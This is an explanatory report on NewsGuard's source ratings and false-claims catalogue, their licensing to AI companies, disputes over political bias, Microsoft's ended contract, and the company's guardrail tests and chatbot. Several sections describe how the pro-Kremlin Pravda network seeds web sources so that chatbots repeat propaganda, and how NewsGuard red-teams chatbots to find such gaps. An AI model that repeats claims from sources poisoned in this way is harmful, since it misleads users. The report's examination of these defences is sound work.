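# NewsGuard's data licensing to AI companies and its catalogue of false claims

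## What NewsGuard sells and how its data are made

NewsGuard is a New York company that rates the reliability of news sources and keeps a catalogue of false claims that circulate online. Steven Brill, a journalist and media entrepreneur, and Gordon Crovitz, a former publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, launched it in March 2018 and run it as co-chief executives. The business is for-profit and has about 50 journalists working as analysts. NewsGuard says that its income comes from subscriptions to a browser extension and a newsletter and from licensing its two databases, and that it takes no money from the publishers it rates. Licensees have included advertisers, news aggregators, researchers, government agencies and, for a time, Microsoft.

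On 15 February 2023, less than three months after the release of ChatGPT, NewsGuard (2023) offered both databases to AI developers under the name "NewsGuard for AI". Developers could use the data to train models to recognise prominent falsehoods and tell stronger sources from weaker ones. They could also show a source's score beside each citation in a chatbot's answer. The company's current product page, *False Claim Fingerprints*, places more emphasis on checking a chatbot's answers and the documents it draws on.

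Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on selected examples to change how it answers. Retrieval means fetching documents, often from the web, for a chatbot to use when it answers a question. A guardrail is a check outside the model that filters its sources or changes its prompts or answers.

### The Reliability Ratings

A Reliability Rating is a score from 0 to 100 for a whole source, such as a website, rather than a single article. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* lists nine criteria with fixed weights.

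| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Has effective practices for correcting errors | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 |
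| Reveals who is in charge, including conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names content creators, with contact or biographical information | 5 |

The first five criteria concern credibility and carry 75 points; the other four concern transparency. Each criterion is pass-fail, so a site receives all of its points or none. NewsGuard concedes that this makes some scores less precise, but considers partial credit unworkable when people have to rate thousands of sites. A site also receives the points for any criterion that does not apply to it, such as the one on advertising if it carries no ads.

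NewsGuard labels sites that score 100 "High Credibility", those that score 75 to 99 "Generally Credible", and those that score 60 to 74 "Credible with Exceptions". It describes sites that score below 60 as unreliable, with the advice "Proceed with Caution" for scores from 40 to 59 and "Proceed with Maximum Caution" for scores under 40. Satire sites and platforms that mainly host users' posts get a description but no score.

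Each NewsGuard rating comes with a written explanation called a Nutrition Label. An analyst examines the site and drafts the label, giving evidence for the judgment on each criterion. If the site seems likely to fail any criterion, NewsGuard contacts the publisher and includes any reply. At least one senior editor and both co-chief executives review the label before publication, and the company aims to revisit every source at least once a year. NewsGuard says it covers more than 35,000 sources that account for about 95% of online engagement with news in nine countries.

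### How a claim enters the catalogue

The second database, False Claim Fingerprints (formerly Misinformation Fingerprints), holds claims that NewsGuard judges provably false, each with a debunk and examples. One entry is the claim that 59% of US residents without legal status collect benefits from SNAP, the federal food-aid programme. The blog post *Undocumented Immigrants Are Not Feasting on Food Stamps* (Currier, 2025) reproduces the notice in which NewsGuard made this claim the "False Claim of the Week".

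According to NewsGuard's *False Claim Fingerprints Process*, analysts find candidate claims for the catalogue while rating news sources and by using AI tools to follow known publishers of falsehoods across social media and the open web. Analysts who know the relevant languages read state media, and the team covering Russian influence campaigns routinely reviews more than 380 sources. Analysts do extra monitoring during elections and wars. They concentrate on the claims they consider most pressing, on subjects such as health, politics, climate change and brands.

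A claim carries the tag "Claim Under Review" once an analyst starts to investigate it. The analyst looks for evidence for and against the claim in primary documents, public data, expert interviews and reporting from sources that NewsGuard rates as credible. The two products are therefore linked, since a mistaken rating could affect which evidence an analyst trusts when judging a claim.

NewsGuard adds a claim to the catalogue only if credible evidence shows it to be clearly false. Claims that merely lack support, or that the analysts cannot settle, do not qualify. For each qualifying claim, an analyst writes a report that states the falsehood, gives the evidence against it and explains how it emerged and where it spread. Several layers of editors and the co-chief executives check the report.

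The analyst then records the data that make the entry useful to software:

- web addresses where the claim appears, with snippets of the text
- related search terms, keywords and hashtags
- the claim's origin, start date and geographical spread
- an assessment of its risk of harm

People rarely repeat a falsehood in the same words, so a program that searched only for the sentence about 59% would miss most paraphrases. The snippets and keywords give the program more text to match. Analysts later add new variations of the claim and new instances from prominent sources. When an unrated source publishes a catalogued claim, an automated alert prompts analysts to consider rating it.

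The intended customers have changed along with the name. The older document, NewsGuard's *Misinformation Fingerprints™ Process*, addressed social media companies first, alongside defence and intelligence agencies. Its successor more broadly addresses technology companies that want their products to give users reliable information.

Published figures for the catalogue's size count different things. A staff report by the House Committee on Small Business (2024), which was hostile to NewsGuard, used the company's annual reports to give totals of 762 claims at the end of 2021, 1,122 a year later and 1,887 at the end of 2023. NewsGuard's recent headline numbers are for instances, meaning individual appearances of a claim in a post, article or video. The product page gives more than 42,000 instances, and *Global Leader in Information Reliability*, the company's "about" page as it stood in November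 2026, gives more than 64,000. One claim can have many instances, so the number of claims now in the catalogue cannot be calculated from these figures.

### The Pentagon contract

The US Department of Defense helped fund the catalogue. It awarded NewsGuard $749,387 for work from September 2021 to December 2022, under a programme that pays small businesses for research with commercial potential. According to the House Committee on Small Business, the department used the catalogue to assess state-controlled media in seven allied countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NewsGuard also had to approach the department's partners that had AI or social-media monitoring tools, so that they could build the catalogue into their systems. Another task was to add a data field for the specific wording an outlet used to convey a false claim. This field sounds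 much like the text snippets in today's entries.

Crovitz has described the company's government deals as licences for access to existing data. The committee disputes this, and its evidence on this point is stronger, because NewsGuard described the award in its annual report for 2021 as a means to "further develop" the catalogue. The committee's broader claim, that the US government was funding censorship, does not follow from the work plan. The visible parts of the plan concern foreign state media, and heavy redactions leave the rest unclear.

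NewsGuard received two smaller awards, $25,000 in 2020 and $50,000 in 2022, through a contractor for the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which worked against foreign propaganda. NewsGuard says it receives no US government funding today and has executed no contracts with the government since 2021. It says the earlier work covered campaigns by states such as Russia, China and Iran.

### China Daily and Newsmax

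In June 2026, an article in the conservative *Washington Free Beacon* criticized the use of NewsGuard's ratings as data for AI. *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* (Sibarium, 2026) reported that NewsGuard gave the Chinese state-owned newspaper *China Daily* 44.5 points and the conservative American outlet Newsmax 20. The broadcaster China Global Television Network also scored 44.5, while One America News Network scored 22.5 and *The Federalist* 17.5. Sibarium argued that a model trained on these ratings would treat many American sources as less reliable than Chinese propaganda.

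Almost the whole gap between *China Daily* and Newsmax comes from the 22-point pass-fail criterion on how much false content an outlet publishes, which *China Daily* passed and Newsmax failed. Without those points *China Daily* would have 22.5, barely more than Newsmax, and would fall into the lowest band. Both outlets must also have failed the 18-point criterion on responsible reporting, because if either had passed it, no combination of the other criteria would produce its total. NewsGuard therefore regards both as unreliable.

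Matt Skibinski, NewsGuard's chief operating officer, defended that judgment partly by telling the Free Beacon that *China Daily* did not publish false or egregiously misleading claims often enough to fail, whereas Newsmax did. NewsGuard's own assessment of *China Daily* records misleading and unsubstantiated content, including denials of considerable evidence of abuses against Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Skibinski's examples from Newsmax included an interview about the killing of Renée Good in Minneapolis, in which a consultant concluded from video that she was driving straight at an immigration agent. Analyses by *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times* contradicted the consultant's conclusion. The published criterion does not specify how many false claims amount to a fail, so an outsider cannot check what threshold NewsGuard used.

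Skibinski also defended NewsGuard's standard of proof. NewsGuard counts a claim as false only when clear evidence contradicts it, which he called "far better than the alternative" of guessing, though he conceded that China's control of information may protect some falsehoods from disproof. A rating company seems to have little choice, but the rule favours outlets in closed countries. Reporters could compare the Minneapolis interview with video of the event, whereas they have much less evidence to work with when a government controls access to the place, the records and the witnesses.

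The written criteria soften the rule a little. An outlet can fail for promoting conspiracy theories that nobody can strictly disprove if abundant credible evidence contradicts them. A government-owned outlet can fail for repeating its owner's falsehoods accurately but uncritically. Both provisions depend on contrary evidence, so neither solves the problem of a state that suppresses it. Gene Hamilton, president of the conservative group America First Legal, would prefer NewsGuard not to rate Chinese outlets at all. That would avoid the embarrassing comparison, but it would also remove *China Daily*'s current warning to proceed with caution.

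The same requirement of proof applies to the catalogue. For anyone who builds it into a chatbot, a match with an entry is a reason to distrust a statement, but the lack of a match means very little. The statement may be true, or it may be false but too new, too obscure, still under review or impossible to disprove with the available evidence. The gaps are likely to be widest where a government hides the evidence.

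An older charge of political bias underlies the dispute over two scores. *NewsGuard Ratings System STILL Heavily Biased in Favor of Left-Wing Media Outlets* (Vazquez, 2023), published on the conservative site NewsBusters, reported that liberal outlets scored 25 points higher on average than right-leaning ones. The Free Beacon counted 20 NewsGuard executives and advisers who had given money to Democratic candidates between 2015 and 2022, and six who had given to Republicans. The House committee complained of uneven thresholds. It cited outlets that had passed the criterion on headlines despite running headlines about Donald Trump that the committee considered deceptive.

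Skibinski answered that *China Daily* scores far lower than Fox News, the *New York Post* and many other outlets on the right. Fox News also scores 20 points higher than its left-leaning rival MSNBC. These scores show that NewsGuard does not automatically fail conservative outlets, but its analysts could still apply a vague threshold more strictly to one side.

The *Free Beacon* has a stake in the argument, since NewsGuard rates it too, at 80. But it did find a weakness in its own Nutrition Label. A passage that had gone through NewsGuard's review cited an article about voter registration through medical software as an example of false information. When the *Free Beacon* showed Skibinski web pages that supported the article, he agreed to remove the example. He did not accept that NewsGuard had made a factual error, and said the example had not affected the score.

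### What researchers have found about the ratings

Social scientists use the ratings widely, and some have examined the database itself. In *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*, Lühring, Metzler and colleagues (2025) found that scores and coverage had been relatively stable since 2022, particularly for the United States, France, Italy, Germany and Canada. In slides on the same work, *Best Practices for Source-Based Research on News Trustworthiness* (2025), they reported that a source's score changes only about once in two years. Stable scores are not necessarily correct, and the researchers say plainly in the slides that outsiders can neither reproduce nor validate the ratings.

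Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of expert ratings, including NewsGuard's. Although the sets used different criteria and scales, they broadly agreed on which sites were better or worse, with correlations between pairs from 0.32 to 0.86. Some of the overlaps were small. Professional fact-checkers, for example, had rated only 44 of the 8,178 domains that NewsGuard then covered. The agreement suggests that NewsGuard's rankings are not idiosyncratic, but Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison would not detect a bias shared by all the raters.

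*NewsGuard* (2025), a summary from the Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna institute where several of the Lühring authors work, reports a manual check of sources in the United States, Britain and Germany. The check found that the database included almost all news sites with substantial traffic, and that the missing ones did not lean systematically to either side. However, *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) matched NewsGuard scores to about one million Bluesky posts, or 16% of those that contained a link. The company's 95% figure refers to engagement with news and information, whereas people post links to all sorts of pages. A chatbot that searches the open web will also find many pages without a score.

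About a third of the sources, most of them American, are labelled for political orientation. Among these, right-leaning sources average 26.4 points and left-leaning ones 60.6, according to notes on the Lühring paper on the website of the media researcher Fabio Giglietto. That gap of about 34 points is wider than the 25 points NewsBusters complained about. Lühring attributes it to the outlets: the American market contains many small, highly partisan right-wing sites that lack corrections policies, named editors and other things the criteria reward. The institute announced that the study had found "no bias", but Lühring wrote only that an inherent bias "seems unlikely", which the evidence supports better. The gap could come from differences in the outlets' journalism, uneven judgment by the raters, or both. The agreement with other raters and the even coverage make the first explanation more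 plausible but don't rule out some uneven judgment.

American sources also have a lower average score (57) than sources in Germany and Austria (77), Italy (71) and France (65).

The advice from this research is to use the full score instead of sorting sources into trustworthy and untrustworthy at 60 points, because a few heavily shared sites score close to 60. When the German tabloid site bild.de crossed that threshold, the measured share of untrustworthy links from far-right AfD politicians roughly doubled, although their behaviour had not changed. A developer who blocked every source below 60 would make a chatbot's sources unstable in the same way.

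Even the full score describes a publisher's general record. *Friends as Sensors* (2026), a study of misinformation on social media, uses it to measure the credibility of sources, explicitly not the accuracy of individual articles. A highly rated newspaper can get a story wrong, and Lin and colleagues note that low-rated sites often reprint sound reports from news agencies.

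## How the data work as guardrails, and the evidence that they help

NewsGuard's services for AI companies combine both databases, so that a developer can check individual claims as well as their sources.

The narrowest of these services is FAILSafe for AI, short for Foreign Adversary Infection of LLMs Safety Service. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) NewsGuard (2025) launched it on 10 March 2025, days after an audit in which leading chatbots had repeated claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish propaganda in many languages. FAILSafe covers only Russian, Chinese and Iranian influence operations. It has four parts:

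- The narrative feed lists false claims that these operations spread, with the wording they use, the operation behind each claim and the places that publish it. It held more than 500 narratives at launch, and NewsGuard was adding about three a week.
- The domain dataset lists websites, social media accounts and other outlets directly involved in the operations, so that a developer can keep them out of retrieval.
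- Red-teaming means that NewsGuard's analysts periodically try to make a customer's product repeat known propaganda, to find gaps in its defences.
- Risk briefings warn the customer's safety staff about new campaigns.

According to NewsGuard's product page, *FAILSafe*, customers can receive the data through a direct software connection or a cloud feed. The red-teaming and the briefings depend on NewsGuard's staff. NewsGuard says its red-teaming has reduced failures by two-thirds or more in tests so far. Testing finds weaknesses but does not repair them, so that reduction must also depend on the fixes developers made afterwards.

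Propagandists can get around a list of banned websites by opening new ones. NewsGuard counted 150 domains in the Pravda network in March 2025 and more than 200 by December. Each new domain can supply a chatbot with material until someone adds it to the list. The design NewsGuard presented at the end of that year uses the full set of Reliability Ratings instead, so it can also exclude unreliable publishers that have no link to a foreign government.

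### One question through two guardrails

Skibinski described this design at a webinar in December 2025. NewsGuard's account of the event, *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025), gives an example. The Pravda network had amplified a false claim that Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, staged drone incidents at airports to increase demand for military spending. When NewsGuard's analysts asked leading chatbots whether this was true, several answered that it was and cited Pravda articles.

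Given the same question with the guardrails in place, the system searches for pages about Merz and the drones, and the first guardrail checks their publishers against the ratings. It excludes publishers that repeatedly publish false claims, as well as those owned by, run by or directly involved in a hostile government's influence operation. This removes the Pravda articles.

The second guardrail compares the question with the catalogue. The question matches the entry on Merz, so the system gives the model that entry, with its debunk, as context for the answer. The guardrail also checks the model's response, in case a user asks something general and the model brings up the false claim unprompted. In NewsGuard's demonstration, the answer clearly debunked the claim.

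The two checks partly cover each other's gaps. Filtering search results does nothing about propaganda that a model absorbed during training, but a debunk given to the model may override it. Analysts must finish investigating a claim before they can supply a debunk, while the filter can exclude a known propaganda site on the first day of a hoax. That early period is important. Chine Labbé (2026) said in *NewsGuard AI*, an interview about the company's work, that chatbots repeat falsehoods more often during wars, attacks and natural disasters, when reliable information is slow to emerge.

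Brill said at the webinar that the Pravda network had published about 18,000 articles on average for each of its false claims, filling a void that reliable outlets had left. The debunk made such a difference, he explained, because the guardrails replaced those articles with it, making it "the only data that our machine had." By his account, the answer about Merz relied on a single document written by NewsGuard. This works well if the document is right, but the model has no other source that might expose a mistake in it.

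The matching step could also go wrong. Looser matching would catch more paraphrases of the Merz claim, but it might also catch an innocent question about a real drone sighting at a German airport. NewsGuard uses automated matching in its own monitoring, where a human analyst reviews every possible match, but a chatbot has to answer within seconds, which leaves no time for that review. A false match would do limited damage, because the design adds information instead of blocking the answer, and a capable model may leave an irrelevant debunk out of its response.

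### The December 2025 test

NewsGuard's analysts wrote 30 prompts about false claims from Russian influence operations and gave them to the ten leading chatbots. The chatbots repeated the claims 20% of the time. The analysts then gave the same prompts to a commercial model with the two guardrails, and it repeated none of the claims. It either debunked the claim or explained that reliable sources offered no evidence for it.

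The analysts also asked for a news article advancing a Russian false claim on the Pravda network. Several ordinary chatbots wrote convincing articles, while the safeguarded model declined and debunked the claim. NewsGuard presented this as protection against malign use. The guardrails would stop a propagandist only on products that have them, and many capable models can be downloaded and run without any.

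Skibinski said the guardrails had "completely eliminated" false claims in the responses. That is true of the 30 responses, but 30 are too few to establish a failure rate of zero. If the safeguarded model would fail on a fraction *p* of all such prompts, and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 30 is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.095. The result is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10%, at 95% confidence (one-sided).

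Even so, a system with a true failure rate of 20% would get through 30 independent prompts without a failure only about once in 800 attempts.

The prompts may not have been independent, however. In its monthly audits, NewsGuard puts 30 prompts to each chatbot but bases them on only 10 false claims. It did not say in its announcement how many claims the December test used. If that test followed the same pattern, and if prompts about the same claim always succeeded or failed together, the test would amount to 10 trials. The upper limit would then be about 26%, higher than the average for the ordinary chatbots. This is the most pessimistic reading, since different wordings of a question often get different answers.

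NewsGuard's public summary does not name the base model either, referring only to "a commercial large language model". The full report, *Securing LLMs Against Foreign Influence Operations*, is available to people who fill in a contact form. The omission is serious because a fair test of the guardrails would compare one model with and without them, using the same web search. NewsGuard instead compared its safeguarded model with the average of ten other products. An average of 20% could include some chatbots that failed often and others that hardly failed. If the base model was already among the best, the guardrails may have contributed little.

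The choice of claims matters just as much, and NewsGuard's announcement does not explain how the analysts selected them. Brill's remark implies that the catalogue already contained them. In that case the second guardrail supplied the correct answer each time, and the test mainly measured whether the model would use it. That is useful to know because models sometimes disregard information they are given. But a user may ask about a hoax too new to be in the catalogue, and the system would then have only the source filter and whatever reliable pages it could find. NewsGuard could estimate how well the system handles such questions by deleting some entries from the catalogue before asking about them, but its public account of the experiment includes no such test.

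It also doesn't report any test with true statements. All 30 prompts concerned false claims, so a system that rejected everything it was asked about would also have scored perfectly. To rule this out, the analysts would have needed to include true statements that resemble catalogue entries, such as accurate reports about drones at German airports, and count how many the system wrongly disputed. An AI company would want this number before buying, because most of its users' questions aren't about Russian propaganda, and a guardrail that worsened even a small share of those answers could do more harm than good.

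Timing could have affected the comparison too. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* warns that repeating one of its audits weeks later will probably produce different answers, since chatbots start to cite new debunks as they appear. The comparison is fair only if the analysts questioned the ordinary chatbots and the safeguarded model at about the same time. The company's announcement gives no dates for either set of tests.

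### Evidence from outside the company

Outside research gives some support to the idea behind the guardrails. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, has found in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, the situation Brill described. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Wack and other researchers have also found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers once the articles enter the training data. This finding supports NewsGuard's approach only indirectly, because its system supplies the fact-check when a model answers.

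In July 2026, NPR tested six popular chatbots, all with web access, on 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran, with NewsGuard's help. For each narrative, the researchers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed it was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to the chatbots, and NPR judged the answers against NewsGuard's fact-checks. The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time.

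That leaves roughly a quarter of answers that better guardrails could improve. Some of these were only muddled, but they failed because NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it corrected the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. One of the six chatbots, Anthropic's Claude, cited state-aligned sources more often in its failed answers than in its successful ones, so excluding those sources might have helped. Alternatively, reliable coverage may have been scarce for the harder questions, which would explain both the poor sources and the failed answers.

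The experiment also suggests that the unnamed base model could matter a lot in NewsGuard's test. NPR examined the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. Google's summaries debunked most of the false narratives, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

### NewsGuard AI

NewsGuard has since put both databases into its own chatbot, NewsGuard AI. It launched on 23 June 2026 as a service for questions about the news, at $6 a month after a free introductory period (NewsGuard, 2026). In September it reached France, Italy, Germany, Austria and the United Kingdom, where it costs €8. The underlying model was built by others, and Labbé describes the chatbot as existing language models connected to the two databases.

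The NewsGuard AI chatbot draws its answers from about 12,000 approved sources, a third of the more than 36,000 that NewsGuard has rated. They include newspapers, broadcasters, opinion sites and individual newsletters, as well as the websites of governments, hospitals, think tanks and research universities. NewsGuard excludes sources that promote provably false claims, are run by a foreign adversary, or score below 60. Lühring and colleagues advise against fixed cut-offs of this kind. FAILSafe gives customers a list of sources to avoid, whereas the chatbot may use only sources on its approved list. This keeps out new propaganda sites by default, but it also keeps out reliable sites that NewsGuard has not yet rated.

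NewsGuard AI also checks the catalogue, so it can cite a debunk when a user asks about a known falsehood. It has 41 "editorial safeguards", including requirements to cite a source for every fact, report all sides even-handedly and suggest further questions. NewsGuard says its journalists "trained" the chatbot with these safeguards, but its policy on using AI refers to "strict editorial instructions", which is probably more accurate because the chatbot runs on another company's model. The chatbot also refuses to write essays or reports, a restriction that NewsGuard promotes to schools.

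NewsGuard promises to share revenue equally with the publishers that the chatbot cites. Brian Stelter reported for CNN in *This chatbot wants to solve AI’s news problem* that payments will depend on how often the chatbot cites a publisher's journalism. Brill told him that NewsGuard had informed major outlets in advance and that only two had asked to opt out. Some partners that promote the chatbot, including publishers and bookshops, will also receive half the revenue from subscribers they bring in. Abu-Fadel (2026) pointed out in *NewsGuard brings fact-checking chatbot to five European countries* that NewsGuard has not disclosed how much it pays per citation. A subscription costs $6 a month, so all the publishers cited would share $3 a month from each subscriber.

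Under this arrangement, a publisher must score at least 60 to earn money from NewsGuard's chatbot. The sums are probably small so far, but publishers near the cut-off now have one more reason to contest their scores.

NewsGuard promises that no hoaxes from Russian or Chinese disinformation networks "will infect its answers". Skibinski was more cautious in an interview with the *Washington Free Beacon*. He said that in NewsGuard's own testing the chatbot performed "much better on factual issues" than general-purpose models, but added, "I don't want to suggest it's perfect." The company could support the comparison by publishing NewsGuard AI's results on the prompts it regularly puts to eleven other chatbots. Its launch announcement includes a comparison on one query. No outside researchers appear to have tested the chatbot systematically, and NPR did not include it among the six chatbots it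 tested.

The most detailed outside examination so far comes from a critic, the *Washington Free Beacon*. Three days after the launch, its *A Media Watchdog Released An AI ‘Fact-Checker.’* described several factual errors by NewsGuard AI. The tool misdated a *Free Beacon* article and was wrong about whether two UCLA administrators were the same person. It also called Dan Morenoff, who runs the American Civil Rights Project, "Jeffrey Morenoff", the name of a sociologist at the University of Michigan.

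Neither guardrail addresses this kind of mistake. Brill said at the launch that the debunking data would "prevent hallucinating", but the catalogue records falsehoods that circulate online, and no false claim about Morenoff's first name was circulating. A model can also misreport a reliable article or add details of its own. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries, NPR reported. Most of these claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabricated.

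The *Free Beacon* complained mainly of political one-sidedness. When asked how many sexes there are, NewsGuard AI called the two-sex framework "overly simplistic" and cited no article defending that framework. Its sources included a personal essay in *HuffPost*, which NewsGuard rates at 87.5, but not an opinion piece by two biologists defending the binary view in *The Wall Street Journal*, which it rates at 100. The article's headline, that the chatbot "says there may be 72 genders", is less fair. In the passage the article quotes, the chatbot attributed a list of 72 gender identities to a MedicineNet article and treated gender identity as distinct from sex.

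The Washington Free Beacon's examples show that the chatbot can break its rule about reporting all sides, even when every source it cites has passed NewsGuard's review. They do not show how often the chatbot is one-sided, because the Free Beacon chose its own questions and did not report how many it had asked.

Skibinski replied that a paywall may have kept the chatbot from reading the *Journal* article. Brill had already told CNN that NewsGuard uses only what publishers make publicly available. The pool of 12,000 sources is therefore smaller in practice, and some of its highest-rated journalism may never reach the model.

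## Microsoft's licence and the question of who else has bought the data

Microsoft is the only major AI developer publicly known to have licensed both of NewsGuard's databases. It began working with NewsGuard in 2018, years before it launched the chatbot now called Copilot, and said in late 2025 that it had not renewed the contract. Most of the evidence about what Microsoft did with the data comes from NewsGuard's marketing. In its statements, NewsGuard does not always distinguish between having access to the data, using it in a chatbot's answers, and training a model on it.

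### From a browser extension to a search engine

The partnership began with a 2018 Microsoft blog post, *Defending against disinformation in partnership with NewsGuard*. Microsoft said it would sponsor NewsGuard's new browser extension, which shows readers a rating beside the news sites they visit. It said it had no editorial control over the ratings and that the aim was to inform readers without blocking any news. The post does not mention Microsoft using the ratings in its own search or news services.

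That changed in 2020. According to MediaPost's *Microsoft To Give Edge Browser Users Access To NewsGuard Tools*, users of Microsoft's Edge browser would get the extension free, while users of other browsers paid $2.95 a month. NewsGuard would also send real-time data to the Bing search engine, and every department at Microsoft could use the ratings and Nutrition Labels. This does not show what Bing did with the data.

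In June 2021 NewsGuard (2021) announced a new three-year licence. Microsoft News and Bing would continue to receive data for promoting trustworthy sources, and Microsoft would continue to sponsor free access at more than 800 public libraries. The announcement quoted praise for NewsGuard from Kate O'Sullivan, a general manager at Microsoft who also sat on NewsGuard's advisory board.

Two years later, *How Microsoft Uses NewsGuard to Support its Trusted, Transparent Technology* (McCoole, 2023) gave more concrete examples on NewsGuard's website. Microsoft's news service, MSN, used the ratings to screen publishers before carrying their articles. Search Coach, a search tool for schools, showed students the scores, and a Microsoft research group used NewsGuard's data to help identify Russian state-sponsored sites for an index of propaganda. Bing displayed ratings beside its results, but only for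 people who had installed the extension.

### What Bing Chat and Copilot did with the data

The strongest claim about Bing Chat, the Microsoft chatbot later renamed Copilot, came in May 2023 from McCoole (2023), in *How NewsGuard’s Misinformation Fingerprints Alert Companies and Governments to the Threats*. She wrote that Microsoft trusted the catalogue as data "to train Bing Chat's large-language models", so that they would give accurate answers about the news and spread fewer false claims. She did not describe the training or quote anyone at Microsoft.

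The wording was more modest in McCoole's July 2023 post on Microsoft's products. She wrote that Bing Chat "can access" the ratings and the catalogue when it handles news topics, and that this input was "one factor" in the system. She also reported that Microsoft had told Ben Smith, editor of the news site Semafor, that NewsGuard's data were an "important signal" that Bing and Bing Chat used to show reliable results.

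That remark is the closest thing to a confirmation from Microsoft that the data affected its chatbot's answers. It is consistent with a search system that uses ratings to help choose which pages to give the model for each question, without changing the model itself.

In *How AI Companies Can Use NewsGuard Trust Data*, McCoole (December 2023) described Copilot as the first AI product to gain access to the data. She explained that AI companies could use the ratings for fine-tuning and the catalogue to check a model's output, but did not say that Microsoft had done either. She said Copilot gave more accurate and nuanced answers than models without the data, but offered no comparison that isolated the data's effect.

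NewsGuard's March 2024 case study, *Microsoft's Copilot*, is worded with similar care. It says the partnership "enables" Copilot to use both databases and that Copilot "can reference" ratings and debunks in its output. People with the extension on Edge may also see ratings beside Copilot's citations. The extension could add those ratings by itself, so they would not prove that Copilot had used a source's score.

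These documents are good evidence that Microsoft's chatbot had access to both databases. Microsoft's reported remark to Semafor makes it likely that the chatbot used the data in some answers, at least through search. The only evidence for the claim about training is a single sentence of NewsGuard's marketing. None of the documents reports how often the chatbot consulted the data.

### Cruz's letter and the end of the contract

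On 23 December 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Cruz objected to Microsoft's support for NewsGuard's media literacy programme in schools, which he called an "Orwellian censorship project". He asked for the terms, amounts, and start and end dates of every agreement between the companies, and for every example of NewsGuard's data in Microsoft's services. Full answers would have settled most of what is still unclear about the partnership.

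Cruz's office summarised Microsoft's response on 6 February 2025, saying that the company had agreed to "disavow" its affiliation with NewsGuard, according to The Federalist's *After Disavowing NewsGuard, Microsoft Still Promotes The Censorship Group*. Microsoft had reportedly described its support as a one-time donation in 2018. It had also asked NewsGuard to remove a line from its website thanking Microsoft for its "generous support" of the media literacy programmes.

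This is hard to reconcile with the earlier record. In 2021 NewsGuard had announced a three-year licence and continued sponsorship of its library programme, and in July 2023 McCoole still called Microsoft a sponsor. Microsoft's web page *Supporting journalists and newsrooms* still listed NewsGuard under "Trusted news ratings" in October 2024. Microsoft may have meant only that it had made a single cash donation for media literacy, and that all its other payments were for the licence. The summary from Cruz's office, as The Federalist reports it, does not mention a licence, so either Microsoft or the office left it out.

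Microsoft removed NewsGuard from its education pages in stages. The Federalist reported that on 12 February 2025 a Microsoft lesson still told students to check NewsGuard's ratings in Search Coach before choosing a search result. A guide to using the ratings was offline by 4 March, and Microsoft took down a similar page after The Federalist asked about it. The Daily Wire reported in *Microsoft Told Ted Cruz It Had Nothing To Do With NewsGuard* that an archived page from 5 September still called NewsGuard "objective" and "reputable". Microsoft deleted the remaining references only days before that article appeared.

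After publication, a Microsoft spokesman told The Daily Wire that the company "did not renew our contract with NewsGuard". The article must have appeared between late October and the end of December 2025, because it refers to December 2024 as "last year" and mentions that two groups had called on Microsoft in late October to cut its ties with NewsGuard. The spokesman's statement probably dates from the same weeks. One of the groups, the conservative Texas Public Policy Foundation, had called Microsoft's earlier claim to have distanced itself from NewsGuard "a facade".

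The contract did not end on the date of the statement. The three-year licence announced in June 2021 would have expired around June 2024. If Search Coach was still showing live ratings in September 2025, Microsoft must have extended the licence or signed another. But the archived page could have been out of date.

The spokesman gave no reason beyond saying that Microsoft consistently reviews its partnerships. Republican pressure came before the announcement, so it may have been a cause, but the timing does not prove that. If the licence had lapsed in mid-2024, Microsoft's decision would have come before Cruz's letter.

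NewsGuard rates The Daily Wire and The Federalist, the two outlets that followed this story, as unreliable. Both joined the State of Texas in suing the State Department over its support for NewsGuard and a similar organisation. Their accounts of Microsoft's motives therefore deserve caution. The spokesman's words and the archived pages are stronger evidence, because Microsoft could dispute a misquotation and other people can look up the pages.

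### Conflicting accounts of NewsGuard's AI customers

Microsoft's contract has ended, and it is unclear who else has bought the data because NewsGuard does not disclose its clients. In June 2026 the Free Beacon, which has a dispute with NewsGuard over its Nutrition Label, asked NewsGuard and several AI companies about this. Microsoft and Anthropic said they did not use the data to train their models, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not respond. Skibinski, NewsGuard's chief operating officer, wrote that the AI industry had used the data only through FAILSafe, the service limited to Russian, Chinese and Iranian influence operations.

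| Date | Source | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | McCoole, for NewsGuard | Microsoft trusts the catalogue to train Bing Chat's models |
| July 2023 | McCoole, for NewsGuard | Bing Chat can access both databases |
| March 2024 | NewsGuard | Copilot can refer to both databases in its output |
| June 2026 | Skibinski, to the Free Beacon | The AI industry has used the data only through FAILSafe |
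| June 2026 | Microsoft and Anthropic, to the Free Beacon | They do not train their models on the data |
| November 2026 | NewsGuard, on its "about" page | "Top AI companies" use the data |

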